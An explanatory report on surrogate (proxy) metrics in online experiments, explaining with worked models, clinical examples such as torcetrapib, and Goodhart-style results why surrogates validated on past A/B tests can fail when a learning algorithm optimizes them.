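# Why surrogate metrics validated on past experiments fail when a learner optimizes them

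## What a surrogate is and what past experiments show about it

Large online platforms test product changes on a random group of users before releasing them to everyone. For example, a social network that wants to change how its feed ranks posts might show the new ranking to one random group, keep the old ranking for another, and compare the two after seven days. This is called an A/B test. Seven days is enough to count clicks, comments and return visits, but the company mostly wants to know whether more people will be using the service daily in six months, and it can't wait that long for every answer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with over ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical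 experiment lasts between three days and three months.

The usual solution is to base the decision on a surrogate, a metric that can be measured in the first week and has moved together with the six-month result in the past. Industry texts often call the surrogate a "proxy metric" and the long-term outcome that the organization really cares about its "north star". The idea is older than the internet. Cancer trials, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Surrogates give results sooner, and some are also more sensitive. Chou (2026) explains in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that measures such as engagement respond more readily to product changes than retention does, so an experiment of a given size is more likely to detect an effect.

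A surrogate with a good record in past experiments can still fail once a learning algorithm optimizes it. Understanding why requires knowing what that record consists of.

### From short-term measurements to a prediction

The simplest surrogate, which practitioners call an autosurrogate, is the long-term outcome measured over a shorter period, such as 14-day retention in place of 63-day retention. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues gathered found it hard to outperform in most cases. But some outcomes have no useful short-run version. The share of people who visit at least once a month can't be measured over seven days, and hotel bookings are too rare for a week of data to be very informative.

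Where one measurement is too little, analysts can combine several into a surrogate index. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define it as

E[Y | S, X]

where Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term measurements, and X whatever the analyst knew about the user beforehand. In words, it is the average long-term outcome among people with the same background and the same short-term behaviour. Building and using one goes like this:

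1. Collect past data on users for whom S, X and Y are all on record.
2. Fit a model, often a linear regression, that predicts Y from S and X.
3. Run the new experiment just long enough to measure S, and compute a predicted Y for each user in it.
4. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

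With a linear model and random assignment, the predicted long-term effect is the sum of the effects on each short-term measurement, each multiplied by its regression coefficient. Suppose each extra active day in week one predicts 8 extra active days over six months, and each extra comment that week predicts half a day. A ranking change that adds 0.02 active days and 0.04 comments per user in its first week then has a predicted long-term effect of 8 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.18 active days per user.

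Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in 1980s California, whose long-term effect was known from nine years of follow-up. They treated Riverside as the new experiment, set its long-term results aside, and fitted the regression on data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. In the Riverside experiment, the programme raised average quarterly employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built on the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt gave an estimate of 6.1 points, while an index built on a single quarter gave 1.1. The autosurrogate, the effect on employment over the first six quarters, was 11.7 points. This far overstated the nine-year effect because the gains were large early on and then shrank.

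### The two assumptions

Two conditions have to hold for the index to give the right answer. Write T for whether a user received the intervention, meaning the new ranking rule, discount, message or other change under test. The surrogacy assumption, in the form that Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives it, is

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

The classical assumption is that, once the surrogate and the user's prior characteristics are known, knowing the intervention doesn't help predict the long-term outcome. This fails if the intervention has a direct effect, an effect on the long-term outcome that doesn't go through the surrogate. For example, a ranking change might not affect first-week clicks but gradually make people feel that the feed isn't worth opening. Chen thinks direct effects are common in practice. The assumption can also fail without a direct effect if an unrecorded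 user trait affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues point out that permanent changes to a service violate the assumption because they continue to affect users after the measurement window closes.

The other condition is comparability:

E[Y | S, X, new experiment] = E[Y | S, X, past data]

The relation between the surrogate and the long-term outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the data used to estimate it, and those data must cover the range of users and behaviour found there. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. If the old advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them tended to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without interesting anyone in the product, so the old relation cannot predict its effect on purchases.

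A team cannot check either assumption when it relies on them, because the new experiment has no long-term results yet. Completed long-term experiments allow a check, with mixed results. In the job-training data, the program had no detectable direct effect on employment after accounting for six quarters of measurements. A statistical test rejected comparability between Riverside and the other sites, but the discrepancy was about one percentage point and the index's estimate was still close. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If both assumptions held and the relations were linear, an intervention's effect should develop over time in the same way as the metric's ordinary level. It did not, and the difference was far too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.000023).

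### Usage records or past experiments

The DoorDash result bears on the choice of data for estimating how short-term metrics relate to long-term outcomes. Ordinary usage records are the easiest to get. In them, users who were more active in week one were also more active in month six, and a regression measures by how much. But this relation is confounded. People with a lot of free time are active in both periods, while a change that increases week-one activity gives nobody more free time, so it may not increase activity in month six. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement among their experts that this bias should be expected on platforms. They also cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, the music service, in which observational methods sometimes got even the sign of the long-term effect wrong.

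The alternative is to treat each finished A/B test as one data point. The analyst takes each test's effects on the short-term metric and on the long-term outcome, and fits the relation between the two across tests. Random assignment removes the free-time problem within each test, because both groups have about the same amount of free time. The analyst also learns directly how effects on the short-term metric carry over to the long-term outcome, which is what the next decision depends on. For these reasons, the workshop participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments whenever a platform has run enough experiments.

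Many platforms have too few long experiments, because they need at least as many as there are components in the index, and long experiments are expensive. Chance can also make a short-term metric look like a better surrogate than it is. If a few more keen users happen to land in the treated group, the short-term and long-term estimates both come out too high, so across many tests the two will correlate even if no intervention had any effect. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives a synthetic example in which the true effects correlate at only 0.2, while the noise correlates at 0.7 and has twice the variance of the true effects. The raw estimates then correlate at about 0.53. Larger experiments reduce the problem, and so do statistical models that separate noise from true effects, which the paper uses.

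Learning from experiments also requires assuming comparability, but between interventions rather than users. Tripuraneni and colleagues, working at Google with 307 A/B tests of a recommender system, assume that the true effects in a new test come from the same distribution as those in the old ones. They call this assumption strong and unsuitable for some applications, although they found no significant evidence against it in their own tests.

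### What "validated" means

Companies usually validate a surrogate by taking past tests that ran long enough to measure the long-term outcome and checking whether the surrogate would have led to the same launch decision in each. Tripuraneni and colleagues, for example, count an effect as positive or negative if it lies more than two standard errors from zero, and as neutral otherwise. Their "proxy score" is the number of tests in which the effects on the surrogate and the long-term outcome are both significant and have the same sign, minus the number in which both are significant but have opposite signs, scaled so that the best possible score is 1. Their combined surrogate scored 0.67 on tests held back from the fitting, compared with 0.61 for the best single metric.

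Matching decisions is an easier standard than predicting the size of the effect. A surrogate could overstate every long-term effect threefold, with error bars three times as wide, and still lead to the right decision on every launch. This may be good enough for a team that only has to decide whether to launch. The workshop participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they matched decisions, and they thought reversals of sign were rare. They also warned that such validations often have too little statistical power to reveal when an assumption has failed.

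The best-known exercise of this sort comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 arms (the interventions in an experiment) from 200 tests of personalization algorithms. The long-term outcome was a metric's average daily value over the 63 days after users entered the test. The surrogate was a form of autosurrogate, a linear index of the same metric's daily values over the first 14 days. They fitted the index separately on the same users' behaviour in the 63 days before the test and on data from a similar test, and got similar results.

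The statistical conclusion at day 14 matched the conclusion at day 63 in about 95% of cases. If a team had launched every arm for which the index showed a significantly positive effect, 79% of those launches would have been significantly positive at day 63 (the index's precision). The index identified 65% of all the arms that were significantly positive at day 63 (its recall). The mistaken launches were all arms with no significant effect in either direction at day 63.

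This is a good record, though the 95% agreement rate overstates it somewhat. About 79% of the arms showed no significant effect at day 63, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right in 79% of cases. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, so some of the agreement comes from this overlap. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, 7.5 points more than at day 63, so at least 7.5% of conclusions must have differed, which is more than 95% agreement allows. Precision and recall are more informative than the agreement rate. The strongest evidence for the surrogate is probably that there were no harmful launches among more than a thousand arms.

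Zhang and colleagues then considered whether the missed launches matter. Shortening tests from two months to two weeks could increase the number of tests by up to 300%. At a recall of 65%, a team needs only about 53% more tests to collect the same gains, so the shorter tests could produce larger total gains. This calculation assumes that effects add up across experiments and that the distribution of true effects stays the same however many experiments the company runs.

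### Judging a change and training on the surrogate

Whether that last assumption is reasonable depends on where the interventions come from. Each of the 1,098 arms in the Netflix study was a change to a personalization algorithm that people had designed and thought promising enough to test. The arms are a sample of what Netflix's engineers tend to try, which is a small part of everything an algorithm could show a user. Collections of long experiments are often narrower still. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop tests early when the effects are very large in either direction, and they stop obviously bad changes soonest. The tests that run to the end therefore include few very large effects and relatively few harmful ones. The workshop participants generally held that a surrogate index performs well only among experiments of the same class, and that one learned from notification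 experiments could badly mislead a team working on ranking.

None of this counts much against using a surrogate as Netflix did in the study. Someone proposes a change for their own reasons, and the team tests it and uses the surrogate to help decide whether to release it. The surrogate's record on last year's tests is relevant evidence if next year's proposals are similar.

A surrogate can also be used in training, as the reward for a learner. A learner is an algorithm, such as a bandit or a reinforcement-learning system, that adjusts a policy (a rule for choosing what each user gets) to increase the reward. The surrogate then determines which interventions the policy selects, rather than being used to evaluate interventions that people thought of. The learner shifts the policy towards whatever raises the surrogate, through any available causal path. People can do the same when a metric becomes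 their target. One workshop participant described how engagement at day 7 might track engagement at day 60 across a class of past experiments, until someone raises the day-7 figure by sending users a notification every seven days.

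## Why past validation does not cover a learned policy

The old experiments in the notification example were sound, but none of them tested a message timed to arrive just when the company took its measurement. They therefore contained no information about how such a message would affect engagement at day 60. A small model shows how a surrogate can have an excellent record and still be a bad thing to maximize, even if nobody made a statistical mistake.

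### A model with two routes

Suppose a music service uses "likes", the number of songs that people mark as liked, as its surrogate for retention. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, describes this case in *When Proxy Metrics Break*. Someone who discovers a song and likes it probably means to hear it again, so likes are a sensible early sign that the person will stay. But the service can increase likes in at least two ways. It can recommend better songs, or it can make the like button bigger and animate it so that people press it more often. Each is a route, a causal path by which an intervention changes the surrogate, the long-term outcome or both.

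Write m for the list of amounts by which an intervention moves each route. If effects simply add up, the intervention changes the surrogate by s and the long-term outcome by y, where

s = γ·m = γ₁m₁ + γ₂m₂

y = β·m = β₁m₁ + β₂m₂

Here γ₁ is the effect of one unit of route 1 on the surrogate, and β₁ is its effect on the outcome. In an invented example, one unit of better songs raises likes by 1% and retention by 0.10 percentage points. One unit of prompting raises likes by 4% and lowers retention by 0.05 percentage points. So γ = (1, 4) and β = (0.10, −0.05).

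Most of the service's past tests were attempts to recommend better songs. Across those tests the songs route varied with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The designers rarely touched the prompts, so that route varied with a standard deviation of only 0.05, independently of the first. An analyst plots each test's effect on retention against its effect on likes. Leaving sampling noise aside, the slope is

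b = Cov(s, y) / Var(s) = 0.0995 / 1.04 = 0.096

points of retention for each 1% of likes, and the correlation is 0.975. By the standards of the validation exercises in the previous section, this is a superb surrogate. If the movements follow a normal distribution, likes and retention go in opposite directions in only about 7% of tests, and in most of those at least one of the two effects is very small.

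The service now makes likes the reward for a learner. Suppose the learner has a fixed budget of effort, |m| = √(m₁² + m₂²) = c, and set c = 1, which is about the size of a typical past change. Among all interventions of that size, γ·m is largest when m points in the same direction as γ:

m = cγ / |γ| = (1, 4) / √17 = (0.24, 0.97)

The outcome weights β don't appear in this formula. The learner has no information about retention, so it would select the same intervention whether prompting helped or hurt retention.

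| Intervention | Songs | Prompts | Likes | Predicted retention (points) | Actual retention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of better songs | 1.00 | 0 | +1.0% | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| The learner's choice | 0.24 | 0.97 | +4.1% | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| The best choice for retention | 0.89 | −0.45 | −0.9% | −0.09 | +0.11 |

About 94% of the learner's gain in likes comes from prompting. The slope predicts that retention will rise by 0.39 points, but retention falls by 0.02. The best intervention of the same size improves the songs and prompts people less than before. It raises retention by 0.11 points but lowers likes, so a team judging by likes would reject it.

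The slope of 0.096 is a correct summary of the past tests. The trouble is that it averages over the two routes with weights that no longer apply. When routes move independently, with standard deviations σᵢ, the slope is

b = Σ γᵢβᵢσᵢ² / Σ γᵢ²σᵢ²

The learner's own result, per 1% of likes, is Σ γᵢβᵢ / Σ γᵢ², or −0.006. This is the same formula with all the σᵢ equal, so it is what past tests would have predicted if designers had varied prompts as much as songs. They varied prompts much less, which multiplied the contribution of prompting in those tests by 0.05², or 0.0025.

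The same algebra shows when past experiments reliably predict the learner's results. If prompts were as hard for the learner to change as the designers' behaviour suggests, so that each unit of effort changed either prompts or songs by one past standard deviation, the learner would mostly improve the songs. Likes would rise by about 1% and retention by about 0.10 points, exactly as the slope predicts.

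The learner does not always lower retention. In this example, it would still raise retention, though by much less than predicted, if each unit of prompting lowered retention by less than 0.025 points. If prompting had no effect on retention, the learner's choice would raise it by 0.02 points, about a sixteenth of the prediction. Schultzberg describes a similar pattern. He has seen teams ship changes that raised the surrogate by 20%, only to find when the long-term data arrived that the north star metric had barely moved. He gives no count of such experiments, and people designed the changes, so his account is a practitioner's testimony about the mechanism rather than evidence of how often a learner would trigger it.

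### Older versions of the argument

Economists have made related arguments. Goodhart's law, which comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy, is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one economic policy may not predict the effects of another, because people adjust their behaviour when the policy changes. In the likes example, the surrogate fails even though users respond to songs and prompts exactly as they did before and only the mix of interventions has changed.

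Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which resources are limited and the proxy leaves out some of the things that matter. Everything the proxy counts is good, so the model has no counterpart to the annoying prompts, and harm comes from neglecting what the proxy leaves out. Suppose total value is x + y, only x is measurable, and the feasible combinations satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither quantity below zero. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of about 4.25. This is a loss if the starting point was (3, 3), where total value is 6, but a slight gain if it was (2, 2), where total value is 4.

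Neth proposes a condition for when maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are today. The condition is that some uncounted feature is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This seems plausible for a service whose users already get a fair amount of something its surrogate doesn't measure. The result is about where maximization ends up, not how soon things get worse.

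Neth also calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it near the starting point also raises true value. A surrogate can have a good record without being locally valid, as the likes example shows. A learner with a tenth of the effort selects the same mix of songs and prompts and does a tenth of the damage. The past tests showed only that small steps in the directions people usually took were good.

A correlation across past tests doesn't show whether improvements in a surrogate will still be matched by improvements in the target once a learner optimizes the surrogate. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes this point with an analogy to the governor on a steam engine, which adjusts the supply of steam to match demand. Similarly, optimizing a surrogate is useful for as long as improvements in the target match improvements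 in the surrogate.

### Four ways for the relation to break

The model says that prompting raises likes and lowers retention, but not why. Two different explanations fit the same numbers.

One reason is that a policy can affect retention directly, outside the surrogate. Suppose each extra 1% of likes raises retention by 0.10 points, wherever the likes come from, perhaps because a fuller library gives people a reason to return. One unit of prompting then adds 0.40 points through likes, but it also annoys people, which lowers retention by 0.45 points. The past tests hardly show this loss because they changed the prompts very little.

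Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, work out when direct effects cause little bias in the estimated slope. Working on surrogates at Netflix, they borrow a condition from genetic epidemiology called INSIDE, which requires that the direct effects of past interventions be unrelated to their effects on the surrogate. Under this condition, the slope correctly measures the part of the effect that passes through the surrogate, but not the rest. The condition might roughly hold for a few hundred changes that different teams designed for different reasons. It is unlikely to hold for interventions that a learner selects because they move the surrogate a lot, since selecting the strongest route also brings in any direct effect that route has. In the example, the learner's choice adds 0.41 points of retention through likes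 and loses 0.44 points directly.

A learned policy, like any permanent change, can also have direct effects because it keeps acting after the measurement window closes. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two policies lead through the same chain of states until the final step, where one earns a reward of 100 and the other earns nothing, so no measurement before that step can tell them apart. A recommender that behaves well for its first week with a user and badly afterwards poses the same problem. The paper concludes that the standard surrogacy assumption won't hold in most reinforcement-learning settings, where the policy has many possible actions at each step.

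Prediction can still work in such settings. Nam and colleagues replace the standard assumption with a weaker one, that the old and new policies have the same expected future reward given the same early history. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, their estimates from only the first 10% of the treatment period correctly indicated whether the new policy would beat the old one, even though the weaker assumption may not have held exactly. But the old policy must already have produced the kinds of early history that the new one produces. They also evaluated policies they were given, which is easier than predicting the value of a policy trained to maximize that prediction.

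The other explanation for the numbers is that the signal's meaning changed. On this account, likes don't themselves increase retention. They show that someone found a song worth keeping, and a like given because the button was pulsing doesn't show that. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from a newspaper. Perhaps only very dedicated subscribers read certain categories of article, until an intervention induces less dedicated ones to read them too.

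Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the people who read a particular section renew their subscriptions, compared with 60% of everyone else. A campaign brings another 10% of subscribers to that section. An index fitted to the old data predicts that renewals will rise by 0.10 × 30 = 3 percentage points. If reading the section doesn't affect whether anyone renews, the true effect is zero. Comparability would then fail, because the same reading behaviour would no longer indicate the same chance of renewal. Yang and colleagues point out that the comparability assumption is more credible if the historical data already include similar interventions.

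The two explanations require different fixes. If prompting annoys people, the service needs to measure annoyance, but if prompting changes what a like means, the service needs to separate prompted likes from unprompted ones.

A surrogate can also fail when the learner changes the metric in a familiar way but pushes it further than anyone has before. Suppose raising likes by s% changes retention by 0.10s − 0.01s² points. Past tests that raised likes by 0.5% would have raised retention by 0.0475 points, almost indistinguishable from the 0.05 that the straight line 0.10s predicts. At 12%, the line predicts a gain of 1.2 points, but retention would fall by 0.24. Schultzberg thinks such a curve is plausible for likes. Extra likes may stop mattering once someone has hundreds, and forced likes may drive people away by cluttering their library with songs they don't love.

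Bibaut and colleagues make this point more generally. If the surrogate affects the outcome along a smooth curve, the slope across past experiments approximates an average of the curve's gradient near users' starting level. The error grows with the size of the effects and the curvature. Bibaut and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume small effects in digital experiments. That is probably reasonable for one change to a mature product, but much less so for a learner that can accumulate many changes in the same direction.

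Long experiments can't fill this gap, because few of them have very large effects. Few have harmful effects either. Sigerson and colleagues point out that an analyst who uses the surrogate on a harmful change therefore has to assume that it works as well for losses as for gains.

The fourth failure arises when the surrogate is an index, because a learner can raise one component and leave the others alone. In the index from the previous section, each extra comment in the first week predicted half an extra active day over six months. A pop-up that asks people to comment might add 0.4 comments per user. The index then predicts 0.2 extra active days, slightly more than the 0.18 it predicted for the ranking change, even if nobody comes back more often. The coefficient reasonably summarized how comments related to later activity when they accompanied everything else people did that week, but the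 learner gets the same credit for a comment without the rest.

Schultzberg worries particularly about lifetime-value models, which predict a customer's total future value from short-term signals. A team may raise likes by 15%, see projected lifetime value climb, and think it has made customers more valuable. If the team doesn't know what goes into the model, months may pass before anyone notices that the predicted gains haven't arrived. Through trial and error, a learner will find the components that are easiest to move, even without information about what goes into the model.

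The notification sent every seven days works in much the same way, but it targets a date instead of a component. It raises activity on day 7 without necessarily creating the habit of regular use that would bring people back on day 60. Sigerson and colleagues suggest identifying the mechanism an intervention works through and comparing it only with past experiments that worked through the same one. At least one participant thought that more broadly defined metrics could work across different classes of experiment. The route model allows for this if the broad metric captures how each class affects the outcome, but a metric won't necessarily do that just because it is broad.

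### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where an intervention raises the surrogate but lowers the long-term outcome, even though the two are positively related. The learner's choice in the likes example is one such case, and the drug torcetrapib is a well-known real one.

Torcetrapib blocks a protein that transfers cholesterol out of HDL particles, which carry the "good" cholesterol. People with low HDL cholesterol have more heart disease, so a drug that raised it seemed promising. The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to torcetrapib plus a statin or the statin alone. After 12 months on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 24.9%. But these patients also had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher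 rate of death than the comparison group. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths. The investigators stopped the trial early, in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of drug development, attributes the deaths to side effects unrelated to cholesterol, including higher blood pressure and higher levels of the hormone aldosterone. In this report's terms, that is a direct effect. *High-Density Lipoprotein* (2014) argues that side effects can't be the whole explanation, because they would have had to cancel the large benefits expected from both cholesterol changes and also cause the extra deaths. The related drug dalcetrapib didn't raise blood pressure but still failed to reduce cardiovascular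 deaths.

Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, suggest why the expected benefit from raising HDL never appeared. Genetic variants that change HDL cholesterol alone show no association with cardiovascular disease. Only one of four large outcome trials of this class of drug found a significant reduction in major cardiovascular events, and that reduction tracked the fall in LDL. (One of the review's listed affiliations is a company developing a newer drug of the class, but the genetic findings come from other groups.) Most likely, raising HDL does little for the heart, which would explain the missing benefit, and torcetrapib also did harm by another route, which would explain why deaths rose instead of staying level.

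Torcetrapib is weaker evidence against the surrogates that platforms use than it first appears, because the case for HDL was largely observational. HDL was more like a surrogate learned from ordinary usage records than one that had passed 200 randomized tests. The drug shows that the paradox happens and can be deadly, but not how often improving an experimentally validated surrogate would worsen the outcome.

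### When an index gives the right policy

There is also a mathematical case for training on a surrogate, and Yang and colleagues make it. They wanted to decide which subscribers to The Boston Globe should receive discounts so as to maximize revenue over three years, without waiting three years to find out. Let π be a policy, V(π) the average long-term outcome if the company follows it, and Ṽ(π) the average that the surrogate index predicts. They make three assumptions:

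1. The experiment assigned interventions at random, perhaps with different probabilities for different types of user, and every type had some chance of receiving every intervention.
2. The surrogacy assumption holds.
3. Comparability holds.

They then prove that

Ṽ(π) = V(π) for every policy π

A policy's value is an average of each intervention's results among the users who would get it. The experiment measures the short-term results for every combination of user type and intervention, and under the second and third assumptions the index converts those results into long-term ones without bias. The predicted and true values therefore agree for every policy, so the policy with the highest predicted value also has the highest true value.

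"Every policy" here means every way of assigning the interventions that the experiment had already randomized, so this does not contradict the argument from the likes example. The first Boston Globe experiment had one discount, and the second had six interventions. A learner that can vary the wording, timing and ranking of everything a user sees has far more options, and the assumptions have to hold for all of them. In the likes example, surrogacy or comparability fails as soon as the learner relies on prompting. Yang and colleagues call comparability a very strong assumption that is often not exactly true, and caution that their good results at the newspaper may not carry over to very different kinds of action.

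They also show that choosing a policy requires less than estimating an effect. Let τ(x) be the true difference in the long-term outcome between two interventions for users of type x, and τ̃(x) the difference that the index predicts. The second and third assumptions can be replaced by

sign(τ̃(x)) = sign(τ(x))

for every pair of interventions and every type of user. The index may overstate or understate every difference, as long as it never gets the order wrong. When it does get the order wrong, the loss, or regret, is

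∫ τ_{a\*ã\*}(x) · 1{a\*(x) ≠ ã\*(x)} dF(x)

where a\*(x) is the truly best intervention for users of type x, ã\*(x) is the one that looks best on the index, and τ_{a\*ã\*}(x) is the true difference between them. The indicator 1{…} equals one where the two choices differ and zero elsewhere, and F is the distribution of user types. In words, the company loses the value of the better choice over the worse one, for those users to whom it gives the worse one.

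Suppose the index overstates the effect of a discount by $20 for every subscriber. For 80% of subscribers, the true effect on revenue is +$10 and the index predicts +$30, so they rightly get the discount and the error costs nothing. For the other 20%, the true effect is −$15 and the index predicts +$5, so they get the discount too. This loses $15 on each of them, or $3 per subscriber averaged over everyone.

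How large can the error be if surrogacy fails? Yang and colleagues adapt a bound from Athey and colleagues. For users of a given type and a choice between two interventions, the error is at most

√[ (Var(Y) / Var(A)) × (1 − R²_Y) × (1 − R²_A) ]

where A records which of the two interventions a user received, R²_Y is the share of variation in the long-term outcome that the surrogates explain, and R²_A is the share of variation in A that they explain. If the predicted difference is larger than this bound, its sign can't be wrong. Unfortunately, the bound is often too wide to help. If revenue varies with a standard deviation of $100, half the users get the discount, and the surrogates explain half the variation in revenue and 2% of the variation in who got the discount, the error could be as large as $140. Real effects might be a few tens of dollars.

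The workshop participants' view that reversals are rare offers limited reassurance about a learner, because the industry evidence mostly compares a change with the existing product. A learner also has to choose between changes, and the surrogate can rank two changes wrongly even when it gets the sign of each effect right. Suppose that one unit of prompting raised retention by 0.01 points instead of lowering it. Better songs and prompting would then both beat the existing product on likes and retention, so no reversal would appear in the record. Yet likes would rank prompting above better songs, even though better songs would raise retention ten times as much. Two options require one comparison and a hundred require 4,950, so the number of possible mistakes grows quickly, although a mistake matters only if it changes which option ranks first.

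These results concern true averages, but a company has only estimates. A learner that searches for the highest estimate also tends to select overestimates, which is a separate problem.

### If the surrogate carries the whole effect

One objection is that some surrogates cause the long-term outcome, so raising them is a good way to raise it. If a policy could affect retention only through likes, and likes had the same effect on retention wherever they came from, a learner could safely maximize likes.

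This is correct. In the route model it means that β = kγ for some positive number k, so each route helps the outcome in proportion to how much it moves the surrogate. The intervention that maximizes likes then also maximizes retention. Bibaut and colleagues show that under full mediation and a linear relation, the slope across past experiments equals the causal effect of the surrogate, whatever mix of interventions those experiments included. Even Schultzberg accepts this in principle, but he doubts whether a company can know that it is in this situation. It would have to establish both that the surrogate drives retention, rather than moving alongside it, and that the relation keeps its shape at untested levels. Many of the workshop participants also doubted that full mediation holds on their own platforms.

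Mediation also isn't enough by itself when users differ. Suppose half the users have cluttered libraries, and each extra 1% of likes lowers their retention by 0.01 points. The other half are new to the service, and each extra 1% raises their retention by 0.02 points. Prompts raise likes by 3% in the first group but lower them by 1% in the second, which finds them off-putting. Average likes therefore rise by 1%, and an extra 1% of likes increases retention on average. Yet retention falls by 0.03 points in the first group and 0.02 in the second, even though the prompts affect it only through likes. An index can avoid this mistake only if the service's background data distinguish the two groups and its past data show how likes affect each.

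Past tests rarely show whether the surrogate carries the whole effect. If it does, and the relation is linear, the true effects of all past tests lie on a straight line, with a correlation of exactly 1. In the likes example the correlation was 0.975, which ordinary sampling noise would make indistinguishable from 1. Yang and colleagues think surrogacy is more plausible when a company has a rich set of measurements.

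More measurements help in the likes example. Suppose the service also records how many recommended songs people play to the end, and that one unit of better songs raises these completions by 1% while prompting leaves them unchanged. An index that gives completions a weight of 0.1125 and likes a weight of −0.0125 then predicts retention correctly for any mix of better songs and prompting, so a learner could safely maximize it. The correct weight on likes is negative, even though likes alone had a correlation of 0.975 with retention.

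That negative weight is hard to estimate because the only evidence about prompting comes from the past tests. If 60% of users stay and each test has a million users in each arm, the estimated effect on retention has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The typical change to the prompts in past tests moved retention by only 0.0025 points. Even an analyst who knew exactly how far each test had moved both routes would need about 3,000 tests of that size before the estimated harm from prompting was two standard errors from zero. Eight tests would have been enough if each had changed the prompts by a full unit.

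## How stronger search widens the gap

In the likes example, the learner raised likes in a way that reduced retention. But a surrogate can mislead a learner even when it has no such way to raise the surrogate, because it compares so many options.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose each candidate intervention's score, its measured effect on the surrogate, equals its true effect on the long-term outcome plus an error unrelated to that true effect. The error might come from the limited number of users in each test, or from influences on the outcome that the surrogate misses and that vary at random between interventions. The top-scoring candidate will usually be worse than its score suggests, because an error in a candidate's favor makes it more likely to rank first. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner tends to be someone who overestimated the item's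 value.

Let the true effects and the errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If a team compares two candidates and picks the one with the higher score, the surrogate rises by 0.80 on average and the long-term outcome by 0.40. If a learner picks the best of 1,000, the surrogate rises by 4.58 and the outcome by 2.29. In general, for a candidate with surrogate score s,

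E[true effect | s] = s × Var(true effect) / (Var(true effect) + Var(error))

which here is s/2.

The gap therefore grows from 0.40 to 2.29 as search strength (how hard the learner selects for the surrogate) increases. Yet the outcome keeps improving, and a team that knew the two variances could correct the scores, on average, by halving them. This noise doesn't cause harm by itself, but it can lead to bad decisions when interventions cost money. If the highest-scoring of the 1,000 interventions costs 3 units, the company expects to gain 1.58 but loses 0.71 on average.

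Companies have the same problem when they add up the gains from past launches. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, studied 123 past A/B tests at Netflix. They note that the bias shrinks as a company puts more users in each test, but not as it runs more tests. To correct it, they choose the winning arm using some of the users in a test and measure its effect on the others. With this method they estimated that a new decision rule would increase the cumulative gain in the north star metric by about 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule. The method works because the past tests had measured the north star, so it can't correct the score of a new intervention whose long-term outcome nobody has observed yet.

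### Heavy tails and rare harmful candidates

Whether more search keeps helping depends on how common very large errors are. With the normal errors above, an error of 5 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rarer much more slowly as they get larger. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, and the true effects are the same as before. Then one candidate in 125 has an error above 5.

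Among the top 10% of candidates by surrogate score, the average true effect is then about 1.3, much the same as with normal errors. But it is only 0.3 among the top one in a thousand and 0.03 among the top one in a million, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 with normal errors. When errors are heavy-tailed, almost all of the highest scores belong to candidates with very large errors, and those candidates are hardly better than average.

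*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose the error in the score is independent of the true effect and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), while the true effect has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the learner demands ever higher scores, the average true effect of the candidates it accepts falls back to that of a random candidate. If instead the error has a light enough tail and the true effect has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

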